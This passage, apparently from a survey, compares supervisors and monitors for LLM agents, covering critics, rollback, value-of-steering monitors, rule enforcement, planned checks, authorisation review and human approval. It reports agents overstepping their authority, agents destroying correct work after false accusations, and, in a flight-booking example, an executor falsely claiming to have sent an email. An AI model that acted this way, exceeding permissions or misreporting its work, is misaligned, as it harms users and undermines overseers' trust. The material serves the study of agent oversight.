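According to Vasudev and colleagues, every disruption occurred on a task that the agent alone would have solved in the first two steps of a run (step 0 or 1). In one run, the agent was asked when a radio variety show had started and immediately gave the right answer, 1974. After three interventions, it searched at length and answered 2004. In another run, the agent could already name the *Roseanne* star who appeared in *Scream 2*, but an intervention prompted it to search, the search triggered another intervention, and it ran out of steps without answering.

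They therefore recommend waiting until at least step 2. This is sensible for question-answering tasks, where it recovered two to three points. But they classified disruptions by when the agent would have finished, and HotPotQA questions often take only a step or two, so the result doesn't show that early interventions are the most harmful in a long task.

On ALFWorld, restricting interventions to the later part of the run removed Qwen-3-8B's gain. Its success rate was 5.8% with late warnings, the same as without the critic, and 4.3% with late rollback. If a supervisor must wait for a minimum step before intervening, that step should be late enough to protect immediate answers but early enough to allow useful early help.

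Agents may abandon a correct answer simply because they are blamed for a problem. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents finish or inherit correct work and then told them that it had caused a problem. The agents had evidence supporting the work but no way to check the accusation. In one task, an agent accused of causing a certificate mismatch removed a website's valid certificate, even though it had recognised that this would disable secure connections.

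Across 14 models, false accusations led agents to damage their work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did this after finding the evidence that supported their work. MiniMax-M2.7 damaged its work most often, and it is from the same model family as the agent that collapsed under the critic. That could be a coincidence, or these models may generally tend to give in to criticism. A supervisor should at least present evidence for a claimed error and tell the agent to keep its work if the evidence doesn't hold up.

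### Perfect intervention and perfect selection

Suppose the critic never raised a false alarm and intervened in every run that would otherwise fail. Then *d* = 0, and the gain is *p*·*r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA. They compared it with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result:

| Agent | Alone | Perfect intervention | Perfect best of two |
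|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even perfect failure prediction would have added only 4.0 to 7.7 points, compared with 6.7 to 11.0 for perfect selection.

The ceilings also make it possible to calculate *r* and *d* for each agent. For MiniMax-M2.1, the ceiling is 4 points above a baseline with 36% failures, so *r* = 4/36 ≈ 0.11. The actual system lost 25.5 points, so the disruptions must have cost 29.5 points out of 64, and *d* ≈ 0.46. The same calculation for all three agents gives:

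| Agent | Failure rate *p* | Recovery *r* | Disruption *d* | Threshold *d*/(*r* + *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

Each agent failed less often than its threshold requires. The recovery rates are fairly similar, so MiniMax-M2.1 stands out for how easily an intervention derailed it. Vasudev and colleagues also publish recovery and disruption counts for HotPotQA and GAIA combined, but these don't fit the success rates they report. For example, they list 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7, although the critic didn't raise that agent's success rate on either benchmark.

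Best-of-two selection requires a full second run and a way to recognise the better result. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic picked the right one in only 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. A second run can also do harm, for example by booking a second flight.

The second run shows how much of the outcome is luck. Assuming both runs were ordinary ones, a second attempt rescued 11 of Qwen-3-8B's 43 failures per 100 tasks, or 26%, while rollback rescued 18%. A plain second attempt also did better than rollback for the other two agents. A second attempt would presumably "disrupt" some successes too, so part of any measured *r* and *d* is due to chance rather than the supervisor.

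### Why failure risk is a poor guide

A predictor can reach a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied 3,492 runs in which seven models tried to fix the same 500 software issues. AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, and over 99% of those pairs involved two different issues. A score based only on how many other models had failed the issue reached an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the run reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability were known.

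The same effect may partly explain the critic's 0.94 in *The Intervention Paradox*, since its 1,372 test cases came from just 21 tasks.

The cause of a failure determines what could help. A retry is useful if the model can solve the issue but had a bad run, and mostly useless if the issue is beyond the model's ability. A predictor that mainly detects difficulty therefore flags the runs where intervention is least likely to work.

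Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, express this formally. At point *h* in a run, the advantage of intervention *i* is

*τᵢ*(*h*) = *Qᵢ*(*h*) − *Q*continue(*h*),

where *Q* is the expected value of the outcome, including costs. A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. Suppose two flight runs both have an 80% risk of failure. In one, the executor is holding a Saturday seat, and a hint could fix it. In the other, no airline sells a direct Friday flight for under $300, so no hint will help and the supervisor should stop the run. The risk is the same, but the right verdict is different.

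To measure the advantage, they replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Handing over was best at 46% of the points with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best at 48%. These two kinds of point were mixed together across the range of scores, and calibration can't separate them because it changes the scores without changing their order.

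They then trained a small predictor twice, changing only the labels. Its regret, the average shortfall compared with the best action, was 0.51 when the labels recorded whether the run failed and 0.09 when they recorded the value of handing over.

In live tests on 300 new tasks, a controller decided when to hand a run over to GPT-5.4. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48% of runs and achieved 37% success. One trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of runs and achieved 45% success. Handing over every run gave 40% success. On two sets of reasoning questions, the intervention was weaker (the same model checked its own answer), and better decisions about when to intervene brought small gains.

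### DIAL and the reversed signal

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether an agent's uncertainty is a good signal for intervention depends on the task and the model. The intervention in this study tries out candidate actions before the agent commits to one, and its benefit is the difference between the final result with and without this extra computation.

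Token entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, higher entropy was associated with more benefit from intervention for Llama-3.1-8B (a correlation of +0.43) and slightly less for Phi-3.5-mini (−0.16). For Qwen3-4B, higher entropy predicted more benefit on programming tasks and less on HotPotQA.

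Their explanation is that an agent can be uncertain for two reasons, and entropy is high in both cases. The agent may have several promising options, in which case trying them out helps. Or it may lack the information to judge any of its options, in which case further simulation relies on the same inadequate information and can make things worse.

DIAL learns from experiments whether a higher value of each signal makes extra computation more or less useful. At randomly chosen steps, it copies the environment, tries both the agent's own action and the one chosen with extra computation, and records which leads to the better result. It then fits a simple statistical model to predict when the extra computation is worthwhile, using features such as entropy, the number of steps taken and the number of available actions. Random sampling matters because data collected only at uncertain moments could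 not show whether uncertainty is the wrong trigger.

DIAL had a higher success rate than all six fixed-rule methods it was compared with in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. Reversing its learned directions lowered success by 23 to 37 points in the three environments with the strongest signals, and by less than three points in the others.

*From Uncertainty to Action*, a later paper, points out that the extra computation could use the environment's own scoring function. Live agents normally have no such function. Access to it probably explains gains as large as the one on HotPotQA, where Qwen3-4B went from 49% to 95% using eight times as many tokens. DIAL also did harm on Plancraft, a set of crafting tasks, where Qwen3-4B reached 23.3% with DIAL and 29.8% without it.

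### Correcting every step in four ways

DIAL and the controllers of Zhang, Wan and colleagues judge one moment at a time. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared all the moments in a run. They collected 1,864 traces from two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks: AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), ALFWorld and WebShop (online shopping). They then reran each trace from every step except the last, inserting a correction at that step and letting the agent finish. Testing four kinds of correction took about 82,000 reruns.

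| Correction | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own model's comparison of the current state with the goal, and an instruction to keep reflecting |
| Critic feedback | A critique and a corrected next action, after the critic has checked a copy of the environment |
| Stronger model | The next action, written by a more capable model |
| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and suggested actions, based on a note of the agent's frequent mistakes |

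On AppWorld, all four kinds of correction harmed runs that would have succeeded without them. When given at a random step, the most harmful kind lowered the success rate of these runs by 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

Li, Duan and colleagues calculated 14 measures of uncertainty at each step. Together, these partly identified failing AppWorld runs, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the best measures for detecting failing runs were not the best for finding the step where a correction would help. For Qwen, measures that ranked higher on the first task tended to rank lower on the second (a correlation of −0.41).

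P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own output being correct, was the most consistent guide to which step to intervene at, but it was still weak. The median correlation between its ranking of the steps in a run and the benefit of memory-based guidance at those steps was only 0.15. P(True) was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and it did slightly worse than chance for Qwen.

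Corrections usually helped most at a step other than the first error. In runs that a correction could save, the steps where it helped most were around the middle, while the first step judged wrong in hindsight was in the last third. Corrections also helped less after a step judged wrong than after one judged right.

Failure attribution identifies the action that would have saved the run if it had been different, whereas these corrections arrive after an action and can't undo it. In the flight run, the decisive error is the hold at step 4, but a reminder of the date after step 3 would have prevented it.

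The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of correction. Across the four kinds, there was moderate agreement on which runs were salvageable but almost none on where to intervene.

### The value of steering and the harm budget

These results led to a monitor called VoS, short for "value of steering". For correction *m* at step *t* of run *τ*, the steering outcome is the change in the final score:

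Δ*ₘ*(*τ*, *t*) = score with the correction − score without it.

VoS learns to predict this change from the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number. It trains on both failed and successful runs, so it also learns about the damage that corrections do. During a run, it intervenes at the first step, from step 3 onwards, where the predicted value reaches a threshold. After a run, it can instead go back to the step with the highest predicted value, if that value reaches the threshold.

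A harm budget, *α*, sets the threshold by limiting the share of successful runs that VoS may disturb. Suppose there are 100 successful training runs and *α* = 10%. VoS takes the highest predicted value from each run and sets the threshold so that only the ten runs with the highest values would receive a correction. It tries budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30% and keeps the one with the best overall score on the training runs. New runs can differ from the training runs, so the share of successful runs disturbed may exceed *α*.

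The table shows results with memory-based guidance, the most robust of the four corrections. Success means completed tasks on AppWorld and ALFWorld, and average score on WebShop.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5% | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
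| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5% | 71.1% | 78.4% |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7% | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5% | 65.6% | 67.1% |

VoS improved on the agent alone in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. Almost half of the total gain came from the two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the other ten gained 4.9 points on average. The average gain during the run was 6.9 points, which is the relevant figure for a live supervisor because a system can't always rewind a finished run.

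Some of the improvement came from retrying rather than from the advice. To measure this, Li, Duan and colleagues also rewound the agent to the same steps without adding a message. Subtracting the effect of rewinding alone reduced the gain after the run on ALFWorld from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma and from 25.9 to 17.3 for Qwen. For Qwen on AppWorld, the message had no measurable effect during the run. VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 settings.

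The training labels mattered here too. On AppWorld with Gemma, a monitor trained to predict failure raised success by 0.3 points when used after the run, while one trained on measured outcomes raised it by 4.4. When used during the run, the two monitors differed less, with gains of 3.5 and 4.6 points.

### Why the two studies disagree

*The Intervention Paradox* reports mostly harm, and *From Uncertainty to Action* reports gains everywhere. Splitting the disruption rate into two factors helps to explain this:

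*d* = *f* × *h*,

where *f* is the share of successful runs in which the supervisor intervenes, and *h* is the share of those that then fail. A harm budget limits *f*, and a better message should lower *h*.

Vasudev and colleagues used a critic with a fixed risk threshold. It intervened in many successful runs, and its generic warning didn't indicate what the agent should change. If a harm budget had kept interventions to 10% of successful runs, *d* could not have exceeded 0.10, even if every one of those runs then failed. The hypothetical agent with *p* = 0.43 and *r* = 0.12 would then lose at most about half a point instead of 27, although *r* would probably fall as well, because a stricter trigger also misses some failing runs.

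The results of Li, Duan and colleagues show both factors. On ALFWorld, giving Qwen memory-based guidance in every run raised its success rate from 52.5% to 69.0%, so informative correction helped even with no limit on which runs received it. On AppWorld, the same policy lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points, whereas VoS, which did not intervene in most successful runs, raised it by about one point. AgentTether, from Zhao and colleagues, also relies on specific corrections.

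Vasudev and colleagues also tried warnings that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. Compared with the generic warning, these raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for these warnings contains little more than a failure probability and a request to try something else, so their extra length doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

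The studies differ in other ways that could matter just as much. VoS learned from outcomes of the same agent on the same benchmark used to test it, while the critic's training included no ALFWorld data. The studies also used different agents, and VoS corrected each run at most once in the main tests. Neither paper tests the other's design on its own agents, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

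### Waiting for the agent to recover

Agents correct many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks and found that agents recovered from 725 of them (52%). They recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although a few cases took dozens. Intervening at the first sign of trouble would therefore often fix an error the agent was about to fix itself, at the risk of derailing the agent.

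Waiting is safe only while an error can be reversed. If the supervisor in the flight run notices the Saturday hold at step 4 but waits two steps to intervene, the executor will have paid by then.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a predictor that runs when an error occurs and estimates whether the agent will recover. Depending on the agent, it identified 59 to 75% of the errors that persisted, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. They didn't test interventions, so it isn't known whether acting on these predictions leads to more completed tasks. Some persistent errors may be impossible to fix with a hint.

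### Testing a supervisor before using it

These results suggest starting with a matched pilot. The developer runs the agent three times on the same tasks from the same starting states, twice alone and once with the supervisor. Comparing the two unsupervised runs shows how many outcomes change by chance. Comparing the supervised run with the first unsupervised run gives *B* and *C*, which the developer can use to calculate *r*, *d* and the threshold.

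A small pilot can detect a large loss in success but can't confirm a modest gain. The standard error of the change in success is roughly √(*B* + *C*)/*N*. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B had seven recoveries and 11 disruptions, a loss of 4 points with a standard error of about 4. Reducing the error to one point at the same rates would take about 1,800 tasks. With 50 tasks, a developer would probably notice a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's but could easily miss a real improvement of three points.

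The pilot should also determine the earliest step at which the supervisor may intervene. Waiting two steps may be enough for short questions, but Wang and colleagues, whose monitor restarts failing coding runs, got the best balance by allowing no alarms in the first 20 steps. Payments and other irreversible actions need a check at any step.

The right harm budget, meaning the target share of successful runs that the supervisor stops by mistake, depends on whether an alarm only stops the run or also restarts it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 5% budget saved 15 to 20% of tokens but caught too few failures for restarts to be useful. With a 10% budget and restarts, three models solved 3 to 4 percentage points more of the issues but used 21 to 37% more tokens.

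The developer needs to check the actual rate of false alarms on new tasks, whichever budget they choose. *Learn then Bet* (2026) derives mathematical bounds on this rate for monitors that learn their stopping rules from past runs. In a test with a small coding agent, its monitor saved 34% of tokens and stopped 13.64% of the runs that would have succeeded. That percentage is consistent with three out of 22 successful runs, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The total number of correct results fell from 22 to 19, but a developer who looked only at the completed runs would have seen an improvement, because the share of correct results among them rose from 18.3% to 21.6%.

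Whether supervision is worthwhile also depends on its cost. For VoS on AppWorld, writing the correction accounted for only 5 to 7% of the cost of an intervention, and most of the rest came from the extra work the agent did afterward. Monitoring can add a lot of computation even when the supervisor doesn't intervene. Calculating P(True) requires rereading the whole context, which roughly doubles the tokens per step unless the system caches the context. VoS also needs the model's token probabilities, and its training data came from thousands of reruns for each agent and benchmark.

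Suppose a booking agent fails 20% of the time, and a supervisor that costs $0.10 per run rescues 30% of the failing runs (*r* = 0.30) but spoils 2% of the runs that would have succeeded (*d* = 0.02). The supervisor adds 4.4 successful bookings per 100 runs, at about $2.30 each, which is cheap compared with a wrong $265 ticket. If *d* were 0.07, it would add only 0.4 bookings per 100 runs, at $25 each. The calculation should also account for the delay the supervisor adds. The developer should repeat the pilot whenever the agent's model changes, because *d* can be several times higher for one model than for another on the same tasks.

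## How supervisors compare with other ways of monitoring agents

A supervisor is worth using only if a simpler monitor wouldn't do the same job. Developers also use fixed rules, scoring models, human approval and repeated attempts.

| Design | What it reads | When it acts | What it can change | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM supervisor | User query and execution memory | After steps, or when a trigger fires | Almost anything, from a hint to ending the run | Model calls and disrupted runs | Errors its input leaves out, or that it shares with the executor |
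| Rule enforcement | Proposed action and current state | Before an action, after a change, at the end | Blocks or replaces the action, or asks the user | Writing the rules | Anything no rule describes |
| Self-reflection | Executor's own trace | When prompted | Executor's next action or answer | Extra output | Mistakes the executor can't recognise |
| Process reward model | Trace and a candidate step | At each step | Which candidate runs | Training data and scoring | Steps where every candidate is wrong |
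| Uncertainty trigger | Token probabilities | While the model writes | Nothing itself; it calls another mechanism | Usually little | Confident mistakes |
| Planned checks | Result of each sub-task | After each sub-task | Retries the sub-task or replans | Planning, checking and retries | Requirements the planner forgot |
| Authorisation monitor | Request, policy and proposed action | Before sensitive actions | Allows or denies the action | A model call per review | Permitted actions that don't serve the task |
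| Human approval | What the prompt shows | Before selected actions | Approves or rejects the action | Waiting and attention | Errors in prompts that look routine |
| Review after the run | Whole trace or final state | At the end | Whether anyone accepts the result | One review per run | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late to prevent damage |
| Several attempts | Finished attempts | At the end | Which result the user gets | Several full runs | Tasks that every attempt fails |

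There seems to be no head-to-head test of all ten. Most of the evidence comes from separate studies with different agents and tasks.

### Rules enforced before an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules that an agent can't ignore. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. A rule for the flight agent might look like this:

```
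rule @check_travel_date
trigger hold_seat
check !date_matches_request
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the run. The condition is an ordinary function that returns true or false. Here it returns true if the date in the call differs from the Friday in the user query. When it returns true, AgentSpec stops the run, asks the user, carries out a preset action or, as in this example, tells the executor which rule it broke and has it choose again.

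In one test of AgentSpec, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and 333 of those programs set off a rule. On inspection, 58 of the 333 were harmless. The paper reports that AgentSpec catches over 90% of unsafe code, but that figure apparently excludes another 58 programs that didn't contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Because every instruction was risky, the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

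A second test, with a household robot agent, does measure this. Rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero. They also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%, a relative drop of about 7%. Evaluating the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

Writing good rules is harder than applying them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robot, one of them banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

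Rules also miss problems they don't describe. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec with three default rules, which cover file deletion, sending data out and access to system files, but not an agent gradually rewriting its goal. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) points out that an edit can follow every rule and still be premature if the agent hasn't established that the code needs changing.

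Some violations only show up across several steps. *VIGIL* (2026) keeps a record of earlier events and checks each new action against it. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score was 15.8 points higher than the best competing monitor's.

Enforcing a rule can improve task success if breaking it would have ruined the result anyway. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks on tool calls. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the checks raised success because a blocked agent could make a new plan. They also made success more consistent. The rate of succeeding in all five attempts, divided by the rate of succeeding in a single attempt, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The retail tasks showed no such gain. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that blocking unsafe actions one by one doesn't produce safe, completed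 tasks.

### Self-reflection by the executor

An executor can also critique and revise its own work. This requires no second component, but the critique may contain no new information.

According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Huang and colleagues found that models correcting themselves without outside feedback did not improve on reasoning tasks and sometimes did worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) adds that some of the gains in earlier studies may have depended on access to the correct answers. For example, a model asked to revise only its wrong answers cannot change a right one to a wrong one.

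*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that on tasks with an objective answer, revision without new information behaves much like generating another answer. Reflection then adds a second answer but no way to choose between the two. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), reflection greatly changed how agents worked but improved their output only modestly.

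However, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction both with and without outside feedback, though the gains were more stable with it. Agents also have an advantage over a model answering a single question, because tool results are a form of outside feedback. The flight executor could notice its mistake if it reread the hold and saw "Saturday 12 December". But if it believed that Friday was the 12th and the tool returned only the date, it would probably approve its own error.

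### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a run, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. During a run, the process reward model usually chooses among several actions that the executor has proposed.

*SWE-Shepherd* (2026) trains such a model for coding agents. It collects runs on real software issues, labels each action with a reward, and trains a small network to predict that reward from a language model's representation of the text. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) first writes a rubric for the issue without knowing the solution. It then adds each candidate action *a* to the trace and scores the result:

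score(*a*) = *f*(trace so far + *a*, rubric).

The agent can compare candidates this way without running the full test suite on each one. But a score doesn't show what is wrong, and choosing helps only if the candidates differ. If all the flight executor's candidates hold a seat for 12 December, and that date is wrong, the model can only pick a wrong one.

Step scores can add information to a judgement of the whole run. Fan and colleagues, who found that models label too many steps as correct, also had five models choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA questions. Each model first picked the attempts that seemed successful, then used its step labels to choose among those. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reached 56.6% accuracy by taking the first attempt that seemed successful and 64.2% by using the step labels. The percentages fit 53 questions, so the gain is four questions. The other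 four models gained between one and eight questions. Choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 77.4%.

Training data is the main obstacle. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes human labels for agent steps as prohibitively expensive and notes that models trained for one kind of task often fail on another. It instead scores each step without labels, using the difference between a model trained by reinforcement learning and the same model before that training.

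### Uncertainty triggers

An uncertainty trigger can use token entropy, which sums over the probability *p* of every possible next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If the model is split evenly between "11" and "12" when it writes the date, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives "12" 98% and "11" 2%, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, even though "12" is wrong. A trigger based on entropy would therefore miss a confident mistake.

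*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes one such trigger, GUARD. It compares the current entropy with earlier values from the same run, so a model whose entropy is generally high doesn't set it off constantly. It intervenes only at the start of a new reasoning step.

High entropy doesn't show what is wrong, either. In *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025), the tokens that most often crossed the entropy threshold were words like "so", "but", "the" and "perhaps". The paper describes these as useful places to intervene because they steer the reasoning, but a supervisor called at one of them would still have to find the error itself.

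Li, Duan and colleagues compared their VoS monitor with five existing methods that use uncertainty triggers. In runs on AppWorld with Qwen, none of the five did better than the agent alone. VoS beat the best of them in 11 of 12 settings, by an average of 2.9 points across all 12. Uncertainty therefore seems more useful as an input to a trained monitor than as a trigger on its own.

### Checks planned in advance

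Most supervisors decide what to check during the run, but VeriMAP, introduced in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), writes its checks before any work begins. A planner splits the task into sub-tasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes tests for the results. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language model. If a result fails any test, the executor tries again with the error message, up to three attempts in all by default. If every attempt fails, the planner makes a new plan and the work starts over.

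One maths problem was to find a value of *x* at which an equation has no solution for any *a*. The executor answered −2 and 2. A general-purpose verifier accepted both, but the planner's Python test substituted them into the equation and showed that −2 always satisfies it. The executor then corrected its answer to 2.

In the main test, GPT-4.1 planned the work and the weaker GPT-4o-mini carried it out. The generic verifier in the table received the sub-task's instruction but no planned tests.

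| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Plan with generic verifier | VeriMAP | Wrong results accepted: generic | Wrong results accepted: VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several articles | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| Basic programming | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| School maths | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
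| Olympiad maths | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 55.4% |

The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, the generic verifier accepted every wrong result in hard programming, while VeriMAP rejected about three in five of its own. But on olympiad problems, VeriMAP accepted about 94% of its wrong answers. Its tests were also sometimes too strict, rejecting correct results on 19% of basic programming tasks and 22% of hard ones.

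Planning can also make a capable agent perform worse. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 84.4% of questions that spanned several articles, but accuracy fell to 64.6% when it served as VeriMAP's planner and GPT-4o-mini carried out the plans. Planned checks seem best suited to tasks that divide cleanly into parts with testable results.

### Authorisation and safety monitors

Some monitors check whether an action is authorised or harmful instead of whether it serves the task. An agent can complete the user's task through actions that the user or the organisation doesn't permit, or take only permitted actions and still fail the task.

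| | Does what the user asked | Doesn't do what the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Within its authority | Books the Friday seat with the user's card | Books the Saturday seat with the user's card |
| Outside its authority | Books the Friday seat with a company card it had no permission to use | Books the Saturday seat with that company card |

Checking whether an agent completed its task and checking whether it followed the rules can give different results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) examined 2,640 attempts at business tasks with forbidden actions. In 91.2% of them, the agent avoided every forbidden action, but only 66.8% also completed the task. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), 71 of 570 successful runs on one benchmark (12%) contained a policy violation. On the airline tasks of tau2-bench, only 1 of 152 successful runs contained a violation in one set, and 10 of 189 in another. The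 tau2-bench success test compares the final database with the expected one, so a run that makes a forbidden change often fails the task too.

Agents can complete most tasks without exceeding their authority, but they don't do so consistently. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 648 tasks, up to four times each. In 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding the agent's authority, but on average only 33.70% of a task's runs did.

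*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) covers the harder case, in which an agent can't fully reach the goal without breaking a rule. The agent should do the permitted part, stop and report. A supervisor that checks only for completion would wrongly send it back to work, and might push it to break the rule.

OpenAI's Codex has a monitor of this type, called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox, which limits what it can access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it, considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely consequences. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user, according to OpenAI. The company keeps the roles separate because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat the need for approval as another obstacle.

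OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. The approval rate alone doesn't show how accurate the reviewer is, since most requests may be harmless. Approval also doesn't mean the work is good, because an agent can write a useless program without leaving the sandbox.

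### Human approval and review after the run

Asking the user helps when only the user knows the answer, but users who are asked to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, although careful users would also approve most prompts if most were safe. Anthropic also reports that its automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

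Whether a user catches an error also depends on what the prompt includes. A user who sees "Pay $265 for flight 482?" will probably agree, because the price is below $300. The error is obvious if the prompt is "You asked for Friday 11 December. Pay $265 for Saturday 12 December?"

Reviewing finished runs takes no executor time and can't disrupt the executor. It can reveal recurring mistakes, and failure attribution can trace them to particular steps, but it can't recover the $265. Such reviews are also less reliable than they look. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared several evaluation methods on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from tau2-bench. An LLM judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%.

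People labelled 120 of these conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even with the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document. With it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have. The comparison favours the program, because it was given information from the benchmark about whether each task called for a change. A live service would have to work that out.

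### Several attempts and a chooser

A system can also let the agent attempt the task several times and keep the best result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to choose the best attempt, since ordinary judges often give two attempts the same score. Its verifier averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If a judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, the final score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 instead of 5.

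When comparing two attempts to speed up a database query, an ordinary judge produced a tie in 88 of 100 evaluations and chose correctly in the other 12. If the ties had been broken at random, it would have been right about 56 times. Kwok and colleagues' method, with a 20-point scale, was right 77 times and wrong 23 times.

The verifier raised GPT-5.5's success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts per task. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On a set of real software issues, the verifier chose between attempts by three models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

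The same verifier can score a run in progress, but the score may be a poor way to detect failure. On Terminal-Bench, its correlation with the step number was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. The score therefore tends to rise in both, although it may rise less in a failing run.

Running a task several times and keeping the best result can replace supervision if the attempts don't affect one another, their side effects are easy to discard, and the system can recognise a good result. Writing code in separate sandboxes meets the first two conditions, and tests help with the third. Booking a flight fails the second because five complete attempts could buy five seats, though the agent could still compare several search results before paying for one. Kwok and colleagues didn't test a live supervisor on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, so it is unclear which approach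 would make better use of it.

### The flight run under three designs

Suppose the flight agent makes its usual mistakes in three separate runs, monitored first by the AgentSpec rule on travel dates, then by VeriMAP, and then by an authorisation monitor.

| Step | AgentSpec rule | VeriMAP | Authorisation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: hold a Saturday seat | Blocks the hold and makes the executor choose again | No check yet, if holding and paying form one sub-task | Allows it, since a hold costs nothing |
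| 6: pay $265 | The executor pays $248 for the Friday seat, if it chose correctly | The date check fails, but only after payment | Probably allows it, since the user asked for a flight under $300 |
| 8: claim to have emailed the confirmation | Accepts the claim, unless another rule covers the email | The email check fails, and the executor tries again | Has no action to review |

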